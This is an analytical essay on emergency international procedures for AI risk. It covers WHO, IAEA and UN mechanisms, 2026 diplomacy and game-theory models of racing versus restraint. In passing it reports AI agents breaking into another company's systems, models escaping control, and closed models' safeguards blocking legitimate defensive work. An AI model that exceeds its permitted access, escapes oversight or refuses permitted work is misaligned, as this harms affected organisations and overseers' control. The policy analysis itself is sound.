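4. WHO's director-general convenes an emergency committee of independent experts. On 30 January 2020 it met for about five hours, according to a WHO statement that UNFPA China, an office of the UN Population Fund, republished.
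5. The committee gives its advice, and the director-general decides whether to declare an emergency and issues temporary recommendations. These do not bind governments, and they expire after three months unless the director-general renews them.

The 24 hours begin only when a government has assessed the outbreak, so officials can delay the report by avoiding the assessment. The third step reduces this problem by letting WHO start with a newspaper article or a doctor's message.

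Because the WHO director-general makes the final decision, a divided committee cannot block an emergency declaration indefinitely. But the director-general can only declare an emergency, and the regulations do not require presidents or prime ministers to meet afterwards. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes the "pandemic emergency", a higher warning level that governments added in 2024. Leaders can still decide for themselves whether to meet when WHO declares one.

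### How a nuclear alert works

The nuclear procedure is simpler because no committee has to judge how serious an accident is. Under the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a government must report an accident if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape and the release could affect safety in another country.

The government notifies the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and tells them what happened, when and where. It must also notify the IAEA, which passes the warning to other governments and relevant organisations. The government then sends details others need to protect people, such as the likely cause, the amount of material released, the weather and its own measurements. It sends updates as the accident develops and answers questions from affected countries as promptly as it reasonably can.

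Every member must name a contact point available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps the list up to date, so an official who receives a warning at night knows whom to call. Governments could do the same for AI at little expense, without first agreeing on how dangerous it is.

The convention's main weakness is that the country with the accident decides whether it meets the conditions for notification. The convention also requires notice "forthwith" without setting a deadline in hours. A government could still try to hide an accident, but after Chernobyl it had to expect other countries' instruments to expose it.

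### Urgent meetings at the United Nations

The UN Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent and with a veto. Under the Council's rules of procedure, its president must call a meeting if any member asks for one. The UN secretary-general can also bring a threat to international peace to the Council's attention. In urgent cases, the president can send the agenda with the meeting notice, so the Council can meet within hours.

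If members disagree about whether to discuss a subject, nine votes are enough to put it on the agenda, and no veto applies. One member could therefore request an urgent meeting on AI, and neither the United States nor China could block it alone.

The General Assembly, to which all UN members belong, can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request from nine Council members or a majority of UN members. The 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution created this procedure for cases in which a veto has kept the Council from acting on an apparent threat to peace. The Council used it on 27 February 2022, after Russia had vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, and the Assembly met the next day.

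These procedures are far faster than the G20 was in 2008 or 2020, partly because ambassadors already live in New York and can speak for their governments. Their speed doesn't show what either body could do about AI once it had met.

In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" for crises that cut across many fields, and he published the details in March 2023. The platform would have been a set of agreed procedures, not a permanent body. It would have allowed the secretary-general to bring together governments, international agencies, companies and others after a "complex global shock", such as a pandemic or a major disruption of cyberspace.

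Some governments worried about giving the secretary-general so much discretion and about duplicating existing agencies. UN members left the platform out of the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, and asked Guterres only to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to such shocks within its existing authority. The platform could have suited an AI emergency, which might affect security, health and finance at once.

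### How far AI could advance before a meeting

Sixteen months separate the New Delhi summit of February 2026 from the Geneva summit of June 2027. One way to estimate how much AI could change in that time is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

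If that pace held, the time horizon would double about 4.4 times (16 ÷ 3.6) between the two summits, growing roughly 22-fold. If a model could manage a one-hour task at the time of the New Delhi summit, its successor could manage a 22-hour task by the Geneva summit. The same calculation works for shorter delays.

| Delay | Example | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Swedish detection to the G7 statement on Chernobyl | 1.05 times |
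| 60 days | Lehman's failure to the first G20 leaders' summit | 1.5 times |
| 21 weeks | Announcement of the Bletchley Park summit to its opening | 2.5 times |
| 199 days | Lehman's failure to agreement on the Financial Stability Board | 3.5 times |
| 16 months | New Delhi summit to Geneva summit | 22 times |

The long projections are much less certain than the short ones. If the doubling time were six months instead of 3.6, growth between the summits would be about sixfold. Progress also comes in jumps when companies release new models. In addition, most of METR's tasks involve software.

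The calculation measures capability, not risk, so a 22-fold longer time horizon does not mean that a catastrophe is 22 times as likely. But it does show how quickly diplomats' evidence could go out of date. A text based on tests from the time of the alarm might describe models that companies had replaced before leaders signed it.

### What Chatham House would prepare

In its March 2026 paper, Chatham House argues that better-designed summits cannot resolve the current deadlock over AI. The United States and China put national advantage first, international bodies lack power and expertise, and governments disagree about basic facts. A crisis could briefly ease the deadlock, but any good result would depend on work governments had done beforehand.

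The paper compares the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 with WannaCry, a cyberattack in May 2017. It attributes the 2008 response to four conditions: the harm hit all the major economies, experts understood the causes, suitable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act. But during COVID-19, governments argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, and WHO could not enforce its advice.

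WannaCry is the most useful of the three for thinking about speed. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. By that evening, one independent researcher had stopped its spread by buying an internet domain name. A summit called that morning would have met too late to help. The attack led to little international reform because no institution was responsible for dealing with it.

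Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and Chernobyl only partly fits the theory. The harm was unequal and the blame fell on one superpower, conditions that Chatham House considers unfavourable. Yet Soviet experts gave what Blix called a very frank report that August, and the Soviet Union helped draft the convention. A government at fault may cooperate if the others ask it for information rather than an admission of guilt.

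Chatham House recommends several preparations:

- Governments should draft agreements now, in separate parts that they can combine to suit a crisis. A draft limiting HFCs, a group of gases used in refrigeration, was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016.
- AI safety institutes should have a formal role in emergencies, with rapid-response teams that work across borders.
- Each government should give itself emergency powers over AI, subject to courts and parliaments, that take effect under conditions set beforehand.
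- Rival governments need private channels like the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis.
- Developers should build in ways to shut systems down, and officials should rehearse crises together.

The hotline and the rehearsals look easiest to start, since neither requires a government to accept limits on its AI industry. Drafting a treaty in advance is harder, because negotiators may avoid the most difficult clauses when nothing forces them to agree, and those clauses would delay a treaty in an emergency.

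The paper calls preparing for a crisis "second-best" to agreeing rules before one. For existential risk, it may be much worse than that. Governments were able to learn and reform after the financial crisis and Chernobyl, but the survivors of an AI catastrophe, if there were any, might not have that chance.

### An emergency that outsiders cannot see

Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout without Soviet help. In the late 1950s it had set up about 25 stations to measure fallout from nuclear weapons tests, and Jensen and Lindhe report that the stations proved very useful in 1986. Diseases also leave evidence that foreign doctors can find once patients travel, but a dangerous AI model could run inside a company's data centre without producing anything another country could measure.

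The first visible sign might therefore be the harm itself, or control might pass to AI too gradually to produce any single sign. In either case, leaders would have no clear date for the start of the emergency, and even the fastest procedure for calling a meeting would not help until somebody used it.

Private ownership makes it harder for governments to get information about AI risks than about the Chernobyl accident. In 1986 the Soviet government ran the reactor and held the data, so other governments knew whom to ask. Private companies hold most of the evidence about AI, and even outsiders with unusually good access may be unable to share what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping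 other developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one.

The nuclear convention lets a government mark details of an accident as confidential, and other governments must then restrict how they use that information. An AI agreement could include the same protection, so that a company's secrets would be less of a reason to delay a warning. This would work only if the company had already told its own government, and if rival governments trusted one another to keep the secrets.

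## How governments responded to the alarm of September 2026

After the alarm of September 2026, leaders and ministers discussed the danger at the United Nations, during a Chinese state visit to Washington and at a meeting in Paris in November. The AI summit series played no direct part in governments' response. The most concrete result was a promise by the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents, though by early December they had not publicly explained what would count as an incident.

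| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early September | A researcher publicly resigns from Anthropic |
| 14 September | News agencies report a UN call for "urgent action" on AI |
| 20 September | The United States proposes an incident alert system to China |
| 21 September | The UN scientific panel publishes its brief on loss of control, and leaders of 20 countries issue a joint call |
| 22 September | Presidents and the UN secretary-general address the General Assembly |
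| 23 September | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face address the Security Council |
| 24–25 September | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Washington |
| 9 November | Emmanuel Macron gathers leaders and AI companies in Paris and by video |
| 10 November | The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describes the dialogue with China |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet again in Shenzhen |

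### From a resignation to the General Assembly

Concern had been growing since July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In early September a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could escape human control. Digital Journal's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026), an AFP report from 14 September, described the "furore" that followed and the UN's warning of "unprecedented risks".

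A researcher's resignation gives outsiders little evidence about whether any model has become more dangerous. But it is more persuasive than a company's press release, because the researcher gave up a job to make the point.

World leaders were due in New York the following week for the opening of the General Assembly, so they could respond without calling a special meeting. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that on Monday 21 September the UN scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and that Finland and Norway the same day led the joint call for an institution that could convene states when AI models crossed capability thresholds.

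According to the text published by the President of Finland, the signatories also wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries by the next day, one more than on the original list. None of the four governments that had hosted an AI summit were on the original list.

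On Tuesday, António Guterres used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing" of AI. Macron and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine warned that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. He wanted human control, as Finland and Norway did in their call, but he was talking about weapons in a war already under way, while their call was mainly about frontier models that get around their developers' safeguards.

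### What the company leaders asked for

France convened the Security Council meeting of 23 September. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both had signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, which proposed no specific measures, but this time they made requests.

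*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a plan by Amodei that would begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Altman also wanted companies and governments to report incidents quickly and share the reports. He said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which is hard to reconcile with the industry's usual argument that competition makes slowing down impossible.

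Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was more worried about a few companies and countries controlling AI than about powerful AI itself. He told the Council that when his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open model from China instead. Roytburg points out that extensive testing and verification requirements would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. Amodei and Altman may be right about the danger and still benefit from those requirements.

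Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, accepted the warnings. He said the company leaders were warning "in stark terms" that governments could not rely on them to prevent disaster, and promised that Britain would make the control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that such worries did not justify pausing development or creating new global governance.

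China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming an "us-vs.-them clique" and forcing other countries to take sides. He wanted countries to promote open models. Pakistan's representative worried that governments might use safety measures to deny technology to poorer countries. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

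### Why Trump resisted new controls

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). His reported reasons are mostly about competition, and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes him as arguing for unfettered development to keep America's edge. On the morning of 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

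Trump also objects to international control in principle. At the General Assembly, he rejected any "globalist scheme" for AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global rules again in Shenzhen two months later.

The best argument for his position is that an American lead protects Americans from other countries' AI. In November, Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. This argument may well be right if the main danger is hostile states or criminals. A lead helps much less against loss of control, because the system that escapes could be American. The models in the most serious incidents of July 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

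The Department of Justice also offers little protection against a catastrophe. Prosecutors usually act after someone breaks the law, and they have little power over developers in other countries. The threat of punishment may make an American company more careful, but punishing it after an existential catastrophe would not help anyone.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

While Trump was rejecting global rules, Treasury Secretary Bessent was negotiating with China. In Manhattan on Sunday 20 September, he proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal did not cover American chip export controls, although loosening them was one of Xi's main requests that week. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI talks as part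 of wider consultations on trade and the economy.

Xi reached Washington on 23 September. At the White House the next day, he said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". This contradicted Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI alone, though Xi did not say what control would require. The Business Times noted that the two presidents had never before jointly addressed the warnings of a threat to humanity.

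On 25 September, three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet that included the AI agreement. China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

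| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

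"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so the American title can suggest a narrower and more alarming subject than the two sides agreed to discuss. The Chinese text does not use the new term, although *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use it.

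The two versions otherwise match closely, which is a good sign, since governments often describe the same meeting very differently. In these passages, neither government promised to test, slow or limit any model. That is probably why Trump could accept the agreement, because a warning channel doesn't restrict American companies.

The negotiators took only five days to get from the American proposal to the announcement, and leaving chips out very likely helped. The dispute over chips continued separately. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, but Trump and Xi still met three days later.

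China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two presidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

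### The exchange due in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected both sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

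Testing before release was a significant addition, since the September texts had mentioned only an exchange of views. But exchanging test methods would not oblige either side to share the results or hold back a model that did badly. Bessent also said the governments were still setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

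It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. The talks were still due on 17 November, and neither government seems to have announced one by early December. Bessent had said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may count that meeting as the exchange.

Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

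He described that agreement in two ways, saying at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Both would go further than the two countries' earlier understanding on nuclear weapons, though neither would deal with a civilian model that escapes from a company's data centre.

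The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade is already a large part of their agenda, including tariff cuts and a truce they have yet to settle.

### What would happen after an alert

Public statements still omit the channel's most basic rules. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger an alert, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Officials may have agreed on more in private.

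The attack on Hugging Face shows why the definition of an incident matters. Roytburg describes the original American proposal as covering AI incidents related to national security, which might not include an attack by one company's agents on another company. Bessent later spoke of "serious incidents", which could include it. If each government uses its own definition, one may not report an event that the other would want to know about immediately.

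The channel differs from the Cold War "red telephone", to which some people have compared it, because a government depends on its AI companies to notice an incident and report it. Moscow and Washington usually knew what their own armed forces were doing. A government may also hesitate to tell its main rival that one of its models has a dangerous ability or that a laboratory has poor security.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a simple model for the missing rules on reporting AI incidents. The United States and China could write a similar short agreement for AI, with a few agreed examples of reportable incidents, and test it with practice calls.

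### Macron's meeting in Paris

The closest thing to an emergency AI summit was a meeting Macron held on 9 November, in Paris and by video, with about 50 people, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies. "This poses real risks to our collective security," he wrote, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The guest list resembled Bletchley Park's, but the meeting was not part of the summit series.

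Macron's meeting came 56 days after the reports of the UN's call for urgent action, the same time the G20 leaders had taken to meet over COVID-19. He held it on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, which was already on the diplomatic calendar.

The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government published as the "Paris Declaration". It included plans for early warning and a common framework for evaluating models. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, while the Dutch government's copy lists nine of each. The text was open to further endorsements. Signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, which would let a government without its own testers compare models.

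They drew directly on the summit series, citing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul and recognising a role for the international network of AI safety institutes. The Élysée's copy of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the subjects on which participants saw an urgent need for results, but the Canadian copy omits the word.

Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign the declaration. Google, Meta and China did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Britain now hopes to take international standards for AI to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

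### Did it matter that the summit series was absent?

The summit series held no extraordinary meeting, and the Geneva summit is still planned for June 2027. It is unclear whether anyone formally proposed such a meeting or an earlier date for Geneva. The most prominent appeals were for action elsewhere. Finland and Norway called for it at the UN, Britain at the G20, and Amodei and Altman at the Security Council. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, wanted each country to pass its own laws immediately, including ones to license AI companies and halt the most dangerous development.

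One view is that the summit series was unnecessary. The United States and China, where companies build most frontier AI, talked directly and agreed on a channel within five days. Britain had needed 21 weeks to arrange the Bletchley Park summit. The UN let company leaders address governments from every region, and Macron gathered the usual summit guests. An extraordinary summit would also have faced Trump's opposition to global rules, and a large audience might have made it harder for Washington and Beijing to compromise.

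The other view is that the summit series' absence left most countries out. Only two governments can use the new channel. Brazil, India and Nigeria all endorsed the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park, but neither September text gives them any right to hear about an incident, even though a dangerous model could harm people in all three countries. A meeting of the series could at least have let their ministers question the American and Chinese governments about what they had learned.

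The AI safety institutes also had no visible role in the September talks, which Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led alongside negotiations on trade. Yet Bessent wants to discuss testing models before release, which is the institutes' main work. They could also help decide which incidents deserve an alert and check whether other models behave the same way. Officials may still bring them in, since neither government has said who will staff the channel.

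The first view is more convincing about speed. A summit would probably have delayed the bilateral agreement, and Macron's meeting suggests that persuading the Americans to attend would not have been enough to make them sign. But a quick agreement between two rivals gives other governments no guidance, and the Paris Call has too few signatories to provide it. The summit series might have provided it through something modest, such as a video call in October for ministers and institutes to compare evidence and arrange for warnings to reach countries outside the channel.

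## What an international meeting can and cannot do

Ministers at an AI summit cannot order a foreign company to stop training a model, but they can compare evidence, announce what their own governments will do and find out what other governments would accept. How much this achieves depends on why countries are racing to build more powerful AI. A good meeting could change a great deal if each country would hold back as long as the others did, but promises alone would change very little if each would rather race whatever the others did.

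### What governments can do at a summit

According to Belfield, the AI summits have three purposes. Governments share evidence and try to reach a common understanding of the risks. They announce their own measures. They also bring their domestic rules closer together and make agreements with companies.

A government can announce a measure at any time, but a summit gives officials a date to work towards. The United States, for example, issued an executive order on AI just before the Bletchley Park summit. Announcements also show each government what the others are willing to do. A minister considering a rule that would slow down her country's companies will want to know whether their foreign competitors face the same rule. Companies also have a reason to want similar rules, since they would rather not report the same test to each government in a different format.

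Governments can also set deadlines, as they did for the companies' safety frameworks. They can commission work such as the International AI Safety Report and, as Chatham House recommends, draft agreements for use in an emergency.

Summit declarations are not legally binding, and the summits have no inspectors or penalties, so governments have to trust each other's reports or find things out by other means. Governments that attend also cannot act for those that don't, which is a serious problem when so few countries build frontier AI. According to Brookings, the UN scientific panel found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If the United States stayed out of an agreement to limit training, the agreement could cover only about a quarter of that computing power, even if every other country joined.

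### Soft law and hard law

Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, define soft law as non-binding rules that either help to interpret binding ones (hard law) or contain promises that lead others to expect certain conduct. They see a spectrum from treaties to pure politics. The Seoul ministers' plan to propose risk thresholds by a certain date was soft law because it gave others reason to expect those proposals. When governments merely "take note" of a document, as they often did in New Delhi, they create hardly any expectation.

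Governments sometimes keep promises that are not legally binding, so summit declarations can have some effect, though critics are right that many passages are empty talk. President Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting nuclear weapons, in 1979, but gave up on ratifying it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. His successor, Ronald Reagan, also declined to ratify it but said that the United States would respect its limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both countries followed them for several years. Each country could also watch the other's missile sites by satellite. Satellites cannot show what a company is training in a data centre, so a similar promise about AI would be harder to trust.

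Guzman and Meyer give several reasons why governments choose soft law. If everyone only needs to follow the same rule, such as a common form for reporting incidents, any clear text will do and a treaty is not worth the trouble. Another reason is that penalties for breaking a treaty can hurt more than the country that broke it. That country loses some of its reputation and may face retaliation, but the other countries gain nothing from its lost reputation, and retaliating hurts them too. Governments may therefore accept a weaker promise, and a few more violations, to avoid these losses.

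Soft law also suits rules that may soon be out of date. A government that thinks a rule has stopped working can depart from it more easily, and encourage others to do the same, without reopening a treaty. This is a good argument for leaving the details of AI thresholds in soft law, although governments can depart from good rules just as easily.

Binding "hard law" and non-binding "soft law" differ less than they seem to. Most treaties provide no sanctions, and when many countries have signed one, each may hope that another will punish an offender. Guzman and Meyer still think that hard law affects behaviour more, all else being equal. Often it is not equal, because governments may accept more demanding promises when these are not binding. A non-binding text that sets a deadline and a result outsiders can check may achieve more than a vague treaty.

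### Two countries deciding whether to race

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Suppose two countries must each choose between restraint and racing, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good each result is for the country making the choice, taking everything into account, including the risk of catastrophe.

| Choice | If the other country restrains itself | If the other country races |
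|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing, in a trust game | 3 | 1 |
| Racing, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |

In the trust game, a country does best by doing the same as the other. Suppose it thinks the other will restrain itself with probability *q*. Restraint is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Restraint is therefore worth at least as much as racing when *q* is at least 50%.

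A credible meeting can persuade both countries to hold back. If each puts the probability that the other will hold back at 40%, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so both race and get 1 each. If the meeting raises that probability to 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so both hold back and get 4 each without signing a treaty.

A promise may not be credible by itself, however. A country that secretly intends to race would still like the other to hold back, because its payoff is 3 if it races alone and only 1 if both race, so it would make the same promise as an honest country. A country can show it is sincere by doing something a cheat would avoid, such as letting in foreign testers. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also suggest conditional commitments, in which one country commits to restraint if the other does the same. They regard a public statement as a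 fairly weak commitment, though a government that broke it would lose some credibility.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. If *q* is the chance that the other country holds back, racing is now worth 5*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, which is always 1 more than the 4*q* from restraint. More trust would not help, because even a country that is certain the other will hold back does better by racing. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, though they could have had 4 each if both had held back.

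The countries need verification and penalties instead. If a country that raced alone were always caught and lost 2, its payoff would be 3 and the countries would be back in the trust game. If inspectors caught only half the cheats, the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same effect. No summit has yet produced inspectors or penalties, so this is the case in which critics of empty talk are right.

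### Which case does AI resemble?

Many people in politics and industry describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing superintelligence it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may be true, but it does not show that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that stops alone gets 0 in both games. The dispute is about what a country would do if it knew that its rival had stopped.

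Katzke and Futerman argue that if one country stopped racing to build superintelligence, its rival would stop too. A system powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage, the usual reason for racing, would also be disastrous if it escaped control, and a rival might go to war rather than let anyone finish building it. In their numerical example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and restraint alone 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do so.

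A government that believes in the danger might still race if it fears that a rival will go ahead. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. If a meeting persuaded Washington that the chance of China going ahead was only 5%, the same reasoning would favour restraint.

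Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave open whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries develop AGI either at a normal pace or at a faster pace with less attention to safety. Suppose the first country to develop AGI gains 100 and the other gains 20, and a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Speeding up then raises its expected gain by 16 (20% of the difference of 80). If the added danger lowers each country's expected gain by less than 16, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers it by more, both can keep to the normal pace as long as they trust each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that existential risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

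The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, on the online forum LessWrong, calculates how likely doom must be for a mutual pause to be stable. The threshold depends on how bad doom would be compared with how good winning would be. If they are equal, the probability of doom has to exceed 50%. If doom would be 9 times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold falls to 10%, and at 99 times it falls to 1%. A reader objected that a leader who hoped superintelligence would cure ageing might value winning enormously, which would raise the threshold.

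Real rivals are seldom equal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, and assume that a racing country's system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under their formulas, a mutual pause between two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race is stable once each thinks a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between that level and about 8.9 times, a mutual race is also stable, so the two still need to trust each other. Above about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

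If the leading country would win 90% of races in which both countries made the same choice, the country behind will not join a pause until its figure reaches about 3.7, because it has less to lose by gambling. By this reasoning, China should be harder to persuade than the United States, but the American government has resisted controls more openly.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence for now. The group cites the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, but governments dropped severe risk from the texts they endorsed later in Paris and New Delhi. The diplomatic evidence is therefore weaker than the group suggests.

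Companies face a similar choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down development at any time, while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they limit how far they race, because each would lose all its future profits in a disaster. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its latest systems for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival notices.

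A government cannot use any of these models to work out how bad or how likely a catastrophe is. If it thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, it will see a prisoner's dilemma, and if it fears one, it will see a trust game. A government that sees a prisoner's dilemma will race, and its rival should then race too. Promises at a summit can raise trust, but only evidence about the danger can change which game a government believes it is in. So scientists should probably speak before negotiators at an emergency meeting.

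### Five possible responses

Governments that agreed the risk had grown would have several ways to respond. The starting times below are rough estimates.

| Response | Who has the authority | Can others check? | How soon it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared warning | Each government, for itself | Yes, the text is public | Within days |
| Joint testing | AI safety institutes, if companies or their governments give them access | Largely, since institutes can repeat each other's tests | Days for public models, weeks or months for unreleased ones |
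| Delayed release | The company or its home government | Yes for public release, poorly for use inside the company | Days |
| Limits on training | Governments that host the data centres or control the supply of chips | Partly | Weeks if voluntary, probably a year or more if a new law is needed |
| Treaty | Each state under its own constitution | Only as far as the treaty allows inspection | Months for a narrow one, years for one with inspectors |

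A shared warning is the easiest outcome to agree on because it requires no country to give anything up. It could still help officials make the case for action at home, and make it harder for a company that carried on as before to plead ignorance. A good warning would include the evidence and each government's next steps. One that only expressed concern would deserve the criticism that summits produce nothing but talk.

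Joint testing would be a natural second step. Institutes could begin at once with models that anyone can use, but the models that matter most in an emergency may be unreleased. The American institute has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 also asks developers to give the American government up to 30 days of access before release. Brookings notes that the scheme is voluntary, the order never directly mentions testing, and security agencies and the Treasury are in charge. To test an unreleased model, a foreign institute would therefore need the company's permission and probably the goodwill of several American agencies.

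Belfield expects the institutes to need secure systems for exchanging results, and even news such as when a company plans to start training. They could build these systems before an emergency. He also suggests that the institutes specialise, with one studying biological dangers and another studying how models work inside. This would save money but leave fewer institutes able to check an alarming result.

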